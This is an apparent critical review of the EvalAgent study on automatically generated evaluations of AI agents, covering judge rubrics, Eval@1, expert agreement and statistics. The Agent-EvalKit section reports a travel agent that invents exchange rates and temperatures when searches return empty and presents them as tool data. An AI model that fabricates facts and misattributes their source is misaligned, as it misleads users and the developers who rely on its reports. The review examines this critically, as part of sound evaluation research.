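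EvalAgent uses traces for planning but doesn't collect any until its fourth stage, so a developer with a new agent may have none at the start. The experiments avoided this problem by giving the same recorded traces to every set-up that had access to traces, and they tested only planning and code generation. The results therefore apply to an evaluator that already has traces when it chooses its metrics.

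### Where the missing requirement comes from

When a user gives no specific requirements, EvalAgent's blank plan calls for "a minimal number of metrics (1-2 metrics)" on the most critical aspects of the agent's performance. The general planning procedure suggests two to four metrics, and the procedure for writing code sets a target of 200 to 400 lines in two to four files.

EvalAgent's output closely matched these instructions, averaging 1.4 metric classes, 289 lines and 2.0 files. This is good evidence that the model follows instructions, but weak evidence that it learned from the traces how many metrics each agent needed. The model would probably have written five metrics per agent if the template had asked for five.

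The template fixes the number of metrics but leaves the model to decide which aspects are critical to measure. The reusable code offers a strong hint in its example metric, TaskCompletionMetric, which has a judge decide whether the agent "successfully completed the requested task based on input and output". That wording is general enough to suit a hotel agent, a career adviser or a program that processes medical records.

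The accompanying code for reading traces keeps only the user's input and the agent's final response. An evaluation that followed both examples closely would ignore everything else in the trace.

These materials supply answers to several of the decisions that a vague request leaves open:

- Success means doing what the user's query asked.
- The judge grades the answer and ignores the route.
- The pass threshold is 0.7.
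- The purpose is to improve the agent, since the blank report has spaces for root causes, priority fixes and the expected gain in score.

The report only partly resolves how to weight the metrics. It analyses each one separately, which leaves the developer to decide their relative importance. But it also opens with a single success rate, which requires some rule for runs that pass one metric and fail another.

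These are reasonable general-purpose choices. In the invented example of ten hotel searches, a judge of task completion would probably fail the four runs in which the agent ignored the requested amenity, as most developers would want. But it could not detect a made-up price, because it is not given the pricing tool's output.

The model adapts the examples to the agent. For the trip planner, EvalAgent wrote a metric called Itinerary Completeness. It keeps the example's structure, threshold and two inputs, but its criteria cover destination research, local recommendations, restaurants and a day-by-day schedule. The model could have drawn these criteria from the agent's code, the agent's traces or general knowledge of travel.

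EvalAgent made fuller use of traces when it evaluated a database optimiser in which three agents cooperate. Its code used the traces to identify what each agent had done, then checked that the right agent had called each tool. Only a trace can show which agent made a call, but the source code is more likely to show which agent should have made it.

Templates can also spread mistakes. With Sonnet 4.5, 14 of EvalAgent's 40 evaluations failed, nine of them because the metric lacked a method that DeepEval needs to run measurements concurrently. The example metric in Zhou and colleagues' paper also lacks this method, so the model may have copied the omission. An unsuitable metric in a template could affect many evaluations in the same way, and it would be harder to notice because the code would run.

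Zhou and colleagues attribute EvalAgent's success with generic requests both to inferring metrics from observed behaviour and to its skills, which they say provide "principled defaults when user guidance is minimal". Their evidence for the defaults is stronger, because access to traces can't explain why EvalAgent did better than the assistant that planned first. That assistant had the same model, source code, traces and tools, yet it averaged 12 metric classes and often counted keywords.

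The skills may still have helped the model make better use of the traces. To test that, the researchers would have needed a version of EvalAgent with the skills but no traces, which they did not include. All of their set-ups also had the source code, so none worked from behaviour alone.

When a requirement is missing, an evaluator can also draw criteria from the web instead of relying on its designers' defaults. *EvalAgent* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) describes a different system with the same name, which does this for written answers rather than agent runs. Given a request for help with an academic talk, it searches for advice on preparing one, selects pages that appear expert and relevant, and turns their advice into criteria. One criterion, which the user never mentioned, is that the talk should focus on big-picture questions.

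People found these criteria less obvious than ones a model had written without searching, but also slightly less useful (2.46 against 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 3). An evaluator of a hotel-booking agent could similarly search for advice on what makes a good hotel-booking service. That could uncover requirements missing from both the code and the traces, but, like a model's general knowledge, it would only provide requirements typical of such services.

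### The released toolkit

AWS has released its system as Agent-EvalKit, an open-source toolkit that works inside Claude Code and two other coding assistants. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Evaluate AI agents systematically with Agent-EvalKit* (2026), a repost of AWS's account, describes a separate command for each of the six stages. Developers can add plain-language guidance after each command, such as a request to focus on what happens when a tool returns nothing.

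Agent-EvalKit's planning command reads the agent's code and the developer's guidance. Later commands add tracing and run the agent, so on a first pass the toolkit may choose its metrics before it has any record of the agent's behaviour. Traces supply the data for those metrics, but they can influence the choice only if the developer already has traces or returns to the planning stage after running the agent.

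AWS tried the toolkit on a travel research agent with tools for web search, flights, climate data, currency conversion and budgets. The developers had noticed that it sometimes gave suspiciously precise numbers, but they didn't know how often or why. Agent-EvalKit chose three metrics and generated 100 multi-turn test conversations.

| Metric | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Response quality | Whether the answer is coherent and useful | 83.9% |
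| Tool parameter accuracy | Whether the agent gave its tools correct inputs | 64.5% |
| Faithfulness | Whether the answer rests on data the tools returned | 32.3% |

When a web search returned empty or incomplete results, the agent invented exchange rates, temperatures and details of attractions, and presented them as if they came from its tools. The report recommended that the system prompt require the agent to disclose empty results, and that the developers improve how the tools handle errors.

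The gap between 83.9% and 32.3% shows the risk of using a general metric by default. A judge that sees only the question and the answer can easily approve clear, practical advice that contains false temperatures. If the evaluation had measured only response quality, the developers would have seen a fairly good score and no sign of the fabrication. The faithfulness metric needs the trace because only the trace shows that the search returned nothing. Unreliable tools don't affect the metric in these cases, since an empty result can't support any exchange rate, true or false.

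The case is weaker evidence that an evaluator can find the right metric by itself. The developers already doubted the numbers, and AWS doesn't report what guidance they gave the toolkit. A model could have taken the idea of measuring faithfulness from the developers. It could also have chosen that metric from the code alone, because any agent that relies on web searches can invent what it fails to find. The test conversations were also synthetic, so 32.3% doesn't estimate how often real users received invented facts.

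AWS itself advises developers to make specific requests. The account on HKU SPACE AI Hub recommends starting with two or three metrics and describing the inputs, edge cases and failures the developer has seen, because more targeted instructions produce more relevant metrics. It also recommends reviewing the generated test cases before running them and adding situations the developer knows from production.

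A related tool has a more explicit policy for vague requests. Its instructions, available as skills.sh's *EvalKit*, put the user's wishes above anything the evaluator detects in the agent. When the user provides little detail, the evaluator should analyse the agent's code, make "informed guesses" and avoid asking for too much clarification. It should use one or two metrics and no more than three test cases. In its plan, the evaluator records the user's words beside its own interpretation, so a developer can at least spot a misreading. The tool has no separate stage for collecting traces, so behaviour has little influence on its choice of metrics.

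The documentation for Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, includes a sample run of this workflow. The user asks for a plan to evaluate a question-answering agent that searches the web, but doesn't name any quality to measure. The plan has one metric, an "Answer Quality Score" from a judge, with a pass mark of 0.75. The proposed questions are a mix of simple factual ones and ones that need several steps of reasoning.

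The sample report covers only two test cases, both simple factual questions. It gives the agent a score of 100% and a rating of "Excellent", but also recommends adding more varied cases. One of the questions is "What is the capital of France?", which a language model can answer from memory, so the agent could pass even if its search tool had stopped working.

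## How generated evaluations are scored without an answer key

Researchers can check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, but nobody has a list of the correct metrics for a hotel-search agent. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a benchmark without an answer key and had a language model compare generated evaluations in pairs. They call this assessment of evaluations meta-evaluation.

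### The agents and the requests

The benchmark, AgentEvalBench, contains 20 agents that cover 14 domains and use nine software frameworks. One agent monitors and reboots network switches, another answers questions about PDF files, and a third plays tic-tac-toe. Zhou and colleagues class ten of the agents as simple, six as medium and four, including the hotel agent, as hard. The agents have 3.2 tools on average, and two have none.

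Each agent comes with five test scenarios. Those for the career adviser cover job searches, CVs, interview preparation, learning paths and changes of career.

Each agent also has a generic request, "Given the agent codebase and execution traces, create an evaluation code" (or "an evaluation plan" for set-ups that plan first), and a specific one:

| Agent | Qualities named in the specific request |
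|---|---|
| Medical-records agent | "correctness of extracted medical entities and diagnoses" |
| Code assistant | "correctness, efficiency, and best practices in generated code" |
| Recommendation agent | "precision and recall of recommendations" |

These requests vary in how specific they are. "Precision and recall" almost names a pair of metrics, while "best practices" leaves the evaluator to decide which practices count.

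### Comparing two evaluations

For each agent and request, Claude Opus 4.5 acts as a judge and compares the work of two set-ups. It runs as an agent that opens the folders, reads the plans and code, and inspects the traces. It names a winner or declares a tie on each of five dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | Weight without plans | What wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement fulfilment | 15% | 25% | Meeting the user's stated requirements more directly |
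| Metric relevance | 30% | 40% | Covering the essentials with fewer redundant or trivial metrics |
| Code quality and complexity | 25% | 35% | Correct metric logic, then simpler and cleaner code |
| Plan quality | 15% | – | A more complete plan, or an equally complete one at least 50 lines shorter |
| Plan-code alignment | 15% | – | Code that follows its plan more closely |

Zhou and colleagues set the weights by judgement. They gave metric relevance the largest weight because irrelevant metrics are useless however good the code is. The middle column applies when one of the set-ups writes no plan. Its weights are rounded. Exact rescaling of the three remaining weights would give about 21%, 43% and 36%, but the rounding never changes the winner.

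An evaluation receives the full weight of each dimension it wins and half the weight of each tie:

Points for A = sum of the weights A wins + ½ × sum of the weights that are tied

The evaluation with more points wins the comparison.

Suppose two evaluators receive the generic request for the hotel agent. Evaluator A writes two metrics, task completion and amenity match, in 300 lines of code. Evaluator B writes twelve metrics in 1,900 lines, including checks on prices and loyalty points. The judge prefers A on metric relevance and code quality, prefers B on plan quality, and declares ties on requirement fulfilment and plan-code alignment.

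A scores 7.5 + 30 + 25 + 0 + 7.5 = 70, and B scores 7.5 + 0 + 0 + 15 + 7.5 = 30.

If the judge treats the price checks as important and gives metric relevance to B, B wins by 60 to 40, even though neither evaluation has changed. The rubric counts a metric as relevant if it evaluates "what matters for the evaluation goal", but a generic request states no goal. The judge has to guess at one, with no more information about the developer's priorities than the evaluators had.

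The final results also don't reflect the margin of victory. The win-tie rate is the number of wins plus half the ties, as a percentage of all comparisons, so a 60–40 win counts as much as a 100–0 win. Two equally good evaluators would each score about 50%.

Under the judge's rubric, requirement fulfilment is a tie when the request is generic, because there is nothing explicit to fulfil. If there are also no plans to compare, metric relevance decides the result. An evaluation that wins on relevance but loses on code still wins overall, by 52.5 to 47.5.

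The judge didn't apply this rule consistently. Half of the 40 requests were generic, so every comparison between two set-ups should have produced at least 20 ties on requirement fulfilment. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the evaluations, the judge declared only 4, 7 and 9 ties in the comparisons of EvalAgent with the three set-ups that wrote no plan. It must therefore have named a winner for at least 11 of the 20 generic requests in each comparison.

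The other rule is a preference for fewer metrics and shorter code. The judge's instructions describe conciseness as "a virtue" and list 20 or more metrics, code twice the necessary length and plans over 1,500 lines as warning signs. Some correction for length is sensible because language models often favour longer answers when judging, and developers have to maintain the code. But EvalAgent's templates also specify few metrics and little code, so the same researchers' preference for brevity shaped both the system and its test.

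Zhou and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because they consider relative judgements more reliable than scores on a scale. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found good support for this on chat model benchmarks. When judges scored each answer separately, some consistently favoured particular systems, and adding test questions could not remove this bias. Having judges choose between two answers instead almost eliminated it.

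They also introduced a new bias towards whichever system the judge saw first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often in that position. Zhou and colleagues randomised the order for their human experts but don't mention doing so for the model judge. A bias of that size could change the result only when the two systems were close.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, are more critical of pairwise judging. When they added features that a judge liked but that did not improve an answer, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. A judge might similarly favour a tidy two-file evaluation if its neatness distracts from a missing metric.

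### Whether the evaluation works

The pairwise judge compares evaluations mainly by reading them, and code that reads well may still fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report Eval@1, the share of generated evaluations that run without error and give meaningful results on the first attempt.

The second condition is necessary because a program can finish without measuring anything. The assistant that planned before coding wrote programs that caught errors so broadly that they rarely crashed, but these programs often misread the format of the traces and returned zero for every metric.

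Eval@1 counts such constant or all-zero results as failures. An evaluation also fails if it runs on invented, simulated or hard-coded data instead of the agent's real records, or if it treats the agent's own output as the correct answer, because its score is then the same whatever the agent does.

Zhou and colleagues did not apply these conditions perfectly. The definition should have excluded evaluations run on test stubs, which are dummy stand-ins for the real agent. They acknowledge that such evaluations inflated the score of the assistant that had only source code.

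The rule against constant results, read literally, could also reject a sound metric. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five test scenarios, and an accurate metric would then give the same score five times.

Passing Eval@1 is no evidence that the metrics are right, since a program that only counts medical terms could pass. An evaluation can also fail because of a small coding omission, even if its metrics are right. Nine of EvalAgent's failures with Sonnet 4.5 came from a missing method, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that adding it, in about three lines of code, would raise EvalAgent's score from 65% to 87.5%.

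An evaluation can win its comparison and still fail Eval@1. With Sonnet 4.5, EvalAgent won 36 of its 40 comparisons against the assistant that planned first, but only 26 of its 40 evaluations passed Eval@1. At least ten of the winning evaluations therefore crashed or gave empty results when first run.

### Checking the judge against experts

Zhou and colleagues checked the model judge against three experts who had at least three years' experience in AI engineering and had not helped build EvalAgent. The experts compared 40 pairs of evaluations, one pair for each agent and request. Each pair had one evaluation from EvalAgent and one from the assistant that planned first, and the experts did not know which was which. After two hours of training, which included five practice cases, they spent an average of 68 minutes on each pair.

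The experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of comparisons and its rival in 10%, with ties in the other 10.5%. These percentages fit the 200 judgements on single dimensions, as 159, 20 and 21, but they can't be shares of the 40 pairs, because 79.5% of 40 is 31.8. The headline figure therefore probably isn't the share of evaluations that experts thought better overall, and a verdict on the plan counts as much towards it as one on the metrics.

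The model judge picked the same overall winner as the majority of experts in 39 of the 40 pairs, but it matched them only 75% of the time on individual dimensions.

| Dimension | Agreement among experts (kappa) | Model judge matches the experts' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement fulfilment | 0.937 | 95.0% |
| Metric relevance | 1.000 | 97.5% |
| Code quality and complexity | 0.948 | 72.5% |
| Plan quality | 0.885 | 50.0% |
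| Plan-code alignment | 0.700 | 60.0% |
| All dimensions | 0.923 | 75.0% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the model judge's low agreement with the experts on plan quality and plan-code alignment to subjectivity. That is plausible for plan-code alignment, where the experts agreed least with one another. But it doesn't explain plan quality, where the experts largely agreed and the judge matched them only half the time.

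The judge could miss a quarter of the individual verdicts and still get 39 of the 40 overall winners right because most comparisons were one-sided. If the experts' majority favoured EvalAgent in 159 of the 200 judgements, a judge that always named EvalAgent would have matched them in 79.5%, more often than the real judge did. The model judge chose EvalAgent over this rival in 35 or 36 of the 40 pairs, depending on which model wrote the evaluations. If it differed from the experts only once, they must have chosen EvalAgent in at least 34, so always naming EvalAgent would have done well on overall winners too. The expert study is therefore a weak test of whether the judge can recognise the cases in which EvalAgent did worse.

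Zhou and colleagues also repeated the judging with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached the same verdict as Opus 4.5 in 86.6% of cases. Both judges are Claude models, as are the models that wrote the evaluations. Anand found that judges from different model families disagree roughly twice as much as judges from the same family, so a judge from another company would have been a stricter check.

Three runs of Opus 4.5 on the same material all agreed in 76.3% of cases, and pairs of runs agreed in 84.2% on average. Zhou and colleagues compare the three-run figure with a chance level of 33.3%, but that is how often two random choices among three options would agree. Three random choices would all agree 11% of the time.

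However, random choice is too easy a standard here. If a judge favoured EvalAgent 90% of the time, with the exceptions occurring at random, all three runs would agree in 73% of cases. If it favoured EvalAgent 80% of the time, they would agree in 52%. Whether 76.3% agreement is impressive therefore depends on how one-sided the comparisons were.

Some variation is normal for this kind of judging. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models each judge the same pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The answers were deliberately close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely. A majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50. A single run is therefore unreliable for choosing between two similar evaluations.

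### Agreement under a shared rubric

Zhou and colleagues appeal to construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. The agreement among their experts (kappa of 0.923) is weaker evidence of construct validity than it appears, because the experts used the same dimensions, winning conditions and weights as the model judge, and their training included a round to align their judgements.

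Detailed instructions can produce agreement by themselves. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 among people who gave their personal opinion, 0.15 among those given a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines. The guidelines had led people to apply one specified belief about hate speech, and a different set might have produced equally high agreement on different labels.

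The experts probably agreed perfectly on metric relevance for a similar reason. The rubric gives higher scores for covering the essentials with less noise, and three trained people can easily agree that EvalAgent's short list of metrics has less noise than its rival's long one, even though relevance should be the hardest dimension to agree on because it depends on what the developer wants. As with AgencyBench, agreement under a shared rubric is evidence only that the raters applied it consistently. Testing whether the rubric gives high scores to the right things would have required experts who judged without it or who knew what each developer needed.

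Agreement with people also depends on which people are chosen. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each panel was internally consistent, but the two hardly agreed with each other. Narayanan does not conclude that either panel was right. A panel of travellers might likewise disagree with AI engineers about the hotel agent's metrics.

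Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence of validity. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), five runs of a model produced nearly identical ratings, with a reliability of at least 0.994 out of 1. The researchers still had to compare the ratings with an outside survey to find out what the ratings measured.

An answer key makes it easy to tell consistency from correctness. *Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks* (Zhang, Arvin and colleagues, 2026) tested three evaluation tools on 72 labelled runs of two business-analytics agents. Thirty-three of the runs had at least one failure.

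| Tool | Same verdict on every repeat | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenta, which matches text by fixed rules | 100% | 33 of 33 | 39 of 39 |
| PromptFoo, whose judge sees only text | 92% | 29 of 33 | 19 of 39 |
| Strands Evals, whose judge sees the trace | 82% | 30 of 33 | 4 of 39 |

The most consistent tool flagged every run, good or bad, while the least consistent tool was the most accurate. The human reviewer had marked nine faulty runs as passing in the answer key and corrected those labels after the tools flagged them.

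Zhang and colleagues chose the five requirements in advance, so their test covers detecting failures but not choosing metrics. AgentEvalBench could provide a partial answer key for choosing metrics, because it has both a generic and a specific request for every agent. An evaluator could work from the generic request, and researchers could then check whether its metrics cover the qualities named in the specific one, such as location, dates and amenities for the hotel agent. Zhou and colleagues instead have the judge assess each evaluation against the request its evaluator received. Under their rubric, an evaluation written from the generic request loses no points for requirement fulfilment if it never checks the dates.

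## Experiments that varied the request and the access to traces

Zhou and colleagues gave every set-up both a generic and a specific request for each agent. EvalAgent won most of its comparisons with both kinds of request, and it won a larger share with the generic one against three of its four rivals. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its ability to infer metrics from the agent's behaviour. Their results show a large advantage over unguided assistants, but not where the metrics came from.

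### Generic and specific requests

The results for each request combine evaluations written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so each figure is based on about 40 comparisons. The numbers in brackets are EvalAgent's wins, ties and losses.

| Rival | Generic request | Specific request | Difference (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 90.0% (36–0–4) | 97.4% (38–1–1) | −7.4 | 5.4 |
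| Assistant with code only | 100.0% (40–0–0) | 94.9% (37–1–2) | +5.1 | 3.5 |
| Assistant with code and traces | 95.0% (38–0–2) | 81.6% (31–2–7) | +13.4 | 7.2 |
| Assistant that plans first | 97.4% (38–1–1) | 79.5% (31–1–8) | +17.9 | 6.9 |

The counts are the best fit to the published percentages. They fit only if Zhou and colleagues left ties out of those percentages, although they define each tie as half a win. The counts also match the study's overall totals to within two comparisons per rival.

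The last column is a rough guide to how far chance could move each difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of comparisons, then

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Chance produces a difference of more than two standard errors about one time in twenty. Only the assistant that plans first shows a difference that large, at 2.6 standard errors. The formula is unreliable when one side has hardly any losses, so an exact test is safer. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 for the assistant that plans first and 0.08 for the assistant with code and traces. Both results use the same EvalAgent evaluations, so they support each other less than they seem to.

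EvalAgent's advantage is therefore probably greater on vague requests against one rival, and plausibly so against another. The single prompt's result points the other way, but could easily be due to chance.

Eval@1, the share of evaluations that run and give meaningful results at the first attempt, shows a different pattern.

| Set-up | Generic request | Specific request | Difference (points) | Standard error |
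|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | +17.5 | 8.0 |
| Assistant with code only | 20 of 40 (50.0%) | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | +5.0 | 11.2 |
| Assistant with code and traces | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | +12.5 | 9.7 |
| Assistant that plans first | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | +2.5 | 10.4 |
| EvalAgent | 26 of 40 (65.0%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | −2.5 | 10.7 |

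All four other methods did better with specific requests, but only the single prompt's gain exceeds two standard errors, and even that gain has a p-value of 0.07 in the exact test. EvalAgent's score hardly changed.

EvalAgent's lead over the two assistants that also had traces is too large to be due to chance on either generic or specific requests. Its lead over the assistant that had only code is smaller, at six evaluations on generic requests and three on specific ones, and could be due to chance in both cases.

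### Other explanations for the win rate

A win rate can rise because the winner improves or because its rival gets worse. Eval@1 doesn't depend on a rival's performance, and it provides no evidence that EvalAgent did better work on generic requests.

The systems compared with EvalAgent may have done worse. With Sonnet 4.5, the assistant that plans first used 3.3 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and 11.6 minutes per generic request, but 2.7 million tokens and 8.4 minutes per specific one, apparently because it used the specific request to limit the job. EvalAgent used slightly more tokens on specific requests (2.15 million) than on generic ones (2.04 million).

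EvalAgent's template, by contrast, instructs it to use only one or two metrics when the user has given no specific requirements. Its limit is therefore strictest on the requests where its rivals have no limit. A judge that prefers fewer metrics would favour EvalAgent more on those requests, even if EvalAgent had learned nothing from the traces.

The scoring rules add to the problem. Against the three rivals that wrote no plan, an evaluation can win on a specific request by winning any two of the three dimensions. When the request is generic, these comparisons automatically tie on requirement fulfilment, so metric relevance decides the result.

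Metric relevance seems to have decided most of these comparisons, whatever the request. In four of the six comparisons with rivals that wrote no plan, EvalAgent's overall record is identical to its record on relevance. Against the single prompt with Sonnet 4.5, for example, both records are 36 wins and 4 losses. When both sides have plans, relevance and code quality together account for 55% of the weight, so an evaluation that wins on both will win overall even if its rival has a better plan, follows it more closely and meets the user's requirements better.

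The judge's uneven use of the tie rule also favoured EvalAgent. In the six match-ups without plans, the judge named a winner on requirement fulfilment in at least 55 of the 120 generic comparisons. EvalAgent lost only 18 verdicts on this dimension across those match-ups, so it won at least 37 of the generic comparisons, even though nobody had stated any requirements in them. One reason may be that the rubric for this dimension also rewards a "more focused implementation", which again favours short evaluations.

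When EvalAgent was compared with the assistant that plans first, the judge declared 41 ties on requirement fulfilment, about as many as the rule requires. If 40 of those ties came from the generic requests, EvalAgent met the specific requests better in 29 comparisons and worse in 10, with one tie. Under the same assumption, EvalAgent had 17 wins, 8 losses and 15 ties on the specific requests when Sonnet 4.5 judged the same material.

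This is the closest the study comes to checking metrics against a user's wishes. EvalAgent's lead is smaller here than on metric relevance, where Opus 4.5 gave it 65 wins and 8 losses across both kinds of request. The study has no such check for the generic requests. Nobody asked the agents' developers what they had wanted to know, or checked whether the hotel agent's metrics covered dates.

The single prompt's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that EvalAgent won by inferring better metrics. On generic requests, the single prompt beat EvalAgent four times, more often than any other rival did, although only 3 of its 40 evaluations worked. Its evaluations also contained fewer metrics and less code than those of the other three rivals. Four wins are too few to establish a pattern, but they are what one would expect if the judge rewarded short evaluations.

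### Evidence in EvalAgent's favour

EvalAgent's metrics may still have been better than its rivals', and some of the evidence for that doesn't depend on the judge. On generic requests with Sonnet 4.5, EvalAgent never relied on keyword counts alone, while each rival did so for two to five of the 20 agents. It used a judge without any keyword counts for 13 agents, compared with four to seven for its rivals. A metric that gives a closed museum the same score as a planned visit is poor whatever the developer wanted, so an evaluator can avoid that mistake without knowing the developer's priorities.

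The human experts also preferred EvalAgent to the assistant that plans first, and half of the pairs they compared came from generic requests. Zhou and colleagues don't report the experts' verdicts by type of request, so it's unclear whether the experts saw a greater advantage on the generic ones. The experts also used the same rubric as the judge, yet they disagreed with one another about the overall winner in 8 of the 40 pairs.

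A second judge model gave similar results. Across three runs and all four rivals, EvalAgent's win-tie rate was 91.6% with Opus 4.5 as judge and 87.1% with Sonnet 4.5. The gap between judges was largest against the assistant with code and traces, where the rates were 88.8% and 80.0%. EvalAgent's lead therefore doesn't depend on which of the two models judges, although both had the same instructions to value brevity.

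A developer who makes a vague request is probably better off with EvalAgent than with an unguided assistant, but good defaults alone would be enough to produce that advantage. Zhou and colleagues could have tested whether adapting the metrics to each agent also helps by comparing EvalAgent with a baseline that applied the same task-completion judge to all 20 agents.

### What traces and planning add

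The cleanest evidence on the effect of traces comes from comparing two unguided assistants. Both could read the agent's source code, but only one also had the agent's traces. Their prompts were otherwise nearly the same.

| Measure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Win-tie rate of the assistant with traces, overall | 73.2% | 76.7% |
| On requirement fulfilment | 67.1% | 70.0% |
| On metric relevance | 80.3% | 80.0% |
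| On code quality | 72.4% | 80.0% |
| Eval@1 with code only | 18 of 40 (45.0%) | 24 of 40 (60.0%) |
| Eval@1 with code and traces | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 14 of 40 (35.0%) |

The standard error of these win-tie rates is about 7 points, so the preference for traces is well beyond chance. A preference for short lists is unlikely to explain the relevance result, because the two assistants wrote almost the same number of metrics on generic requests (7.1 and 7.2 classes per agent). Traces evidently changed what the assistant measured in a way the judge preferred. This is the study's best evidence that traces help an evaluator choose metrics.

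Two published examples suggest how access to traces affected the evaluations. The assistant with only source code had to invent test data. In one case, it wrote a test about factorials from the names and inputs of the agent's functions, with no record of how the agent handles a negative number. For the medical-records agent, the assistant with traces could read the calls that linked each diagnosis to a standard code, such as E11.9 for type 2 diabetes, and compute precision and recall. But both measures require a list of correct diagnoses, which somebody has to supply because a trace contains only the diagnoses that the agent extracted.

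Traces also made the code less likely to work. Eval@1 fell by 27.5 points with Haiku 4.5 and 25 with Sonnet 4.5, both more than two standard errors. Code that reads a trace has to handle its format correctly, which code based on invented data can avoid. The true drop is probably smaller than 25 points, because evaluations that ran on a dummy agent raised the score of the assistant without traces.

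Zhou and colleagues recommend traces because of the win-tie rates, but in their analysis of the generated code they write that adding traces made evaluation quality worse, because the assistant turned to durations and call counts. The counts behind that claim are mixed. Among the 20 agents, evaluations that used neither a judge nor keywords rose from three to six with traces, which fits the claim, but those that used only a judge also rose, from five to seven. The largest change was in evaluations that used both, which fell from nine to two.

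Both accounts could be true. A trace might help an assistant choose events that matter, such as a failed tool call, but also lead it to measure whatever is easiest to count. The experiments on software tests measured how many faults each test suite caught, but Zhou and colleagues planted no faults in their agents. Their results show that the judge preferred evaluations written with traces, but don't show that those evaluations would reveal more about an agent.

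If traces could supply what a vague request leaves out, they should help most when the request is generic. Zhou and colleagues don't split this comparison by request, but the results against EvalAgent offer an indirect check. On generic requests, the assistant with traces beat EvalAgent twice, while the assistant with only code never did. On specific requests, the assistant with traces won seven times and the one with only code won twice. Traces seem to have helped at least as much when the user had already said what to measure. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they don't fit the idea that traces replaced the missing instructions.

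The evaluator had the source code in every set-up, so these results don't show what an evaluator could infer from behaviour alone. Testing that would require withholding the code and probably disguising the tool names in the traces.

Planning was less useful than traces. With Sonnet 4.5, an unguided assistant that wrote its evaluation directly had a win-tie rate of 73.8% against one that planned first, with rates of 78.8% on relevance and 85.0% on code quality. With Haiku 4.5, the win-tie rate was 56.4%. The unguided plans averaged 584 lines, compared with 134 for EvalAgent's. Planning didn't help the assistant narrow its choice of what to measure, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that planning without structure expands the scope of the work.

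### What Eval@1 measures

The failures show that EvalAgent's Eval@1 score depends little on which metrics it chooses. Its nearly equal scores on generic and specific requests are therefore weak evidence that it copes equally well when it has to choose the metrics itself.

| Cause of EvalAgent's failures | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing method for concurrent runs in DeepEval | 0 | 9 |
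| Other misuse of DeepEval | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong type of data passed to DeepEval | 0 | 2 |
| Misuse of Python's own functions | 6 | 0 |
| Timestamps stored as text and not converted to numbers | 5 | 0 |
| Import and syntax errors | 2 | 0 |
| Empty answer extracted from the trace | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 of 40 | 14 of 40 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute 11 of Sonnet 4.5's 14 failures to its use of the evaluation library, and the two cases with the wrong type of data also occurred there. Only one of its failures came from misreading an agent's behaviour. None of the 29 failures on the list came from choosing the wrong thing to measure.

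The failures also look nearly random across agents and requests. With Sonnet 4.5, three agents had failed evaluations on both requests and eight on only one. If every evaluation had the same independent 35% chance of failing, about 2.5 agents would have failed evaluations on both and 9.1 on only one. With Haiku 4.5, the counts were three and nine, and the same calculation using its own failure rate gives 2.8 and 9.4. The hotel agent's two evaluations with Sonnet 4.5 failed for different reasons. The generic one passed the wrong type of data, and the specific one lacked the method for concurrent runs. A second attempt might well have succeeded, as Zhou and colleagues suggest.

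Access to current documentation had a much larger effect than the type of request. Without it, EvalAgent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 20%, below the assistant that plans first (30%) and the assistant with code and traces (35%). EvalAgent still had its procedures, templates and examples, but these gave it no advantage in producing working code. They may even have hurt its score, because they steer the model towards a library that it can't use correctly from memory. With Haiku 4.5, the number of working evaluations fell only from 25 to 19, which could be chance. Zhou and colleagues note that Haiku wrote simpler code and so avoided some of the library's difficulties.

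The number of metrics also matters. In a further experiment with Sonnet 4.5, Zhou and colleagues had each set-up write exactly one, three or five metrics.

| Set-up | One metric | Three metrics | Five metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with code and traces | 55% | 50% | 30% |
| Assistant that plans first | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| EvalAgent | 60% | 55% | 65% |

With one metric, the three set-ups were about equally reliable. When the unguided assistants could choose the number of metrics themselves, they scored 35% and 30%, so much of their low Eval@1 probably came from attempting too many. EvalAgent kept its score with five metrics, apparently because it reuses code for reading traces instead of rewriting it for each metric. If each percentage comes from one evaluation for each of the 20 agents, the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 15 points. With five metrics,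 EvalAgent's lead over the assistant with code and traces is more than two standard errors, but its lead over the assistant that plans first isn't.

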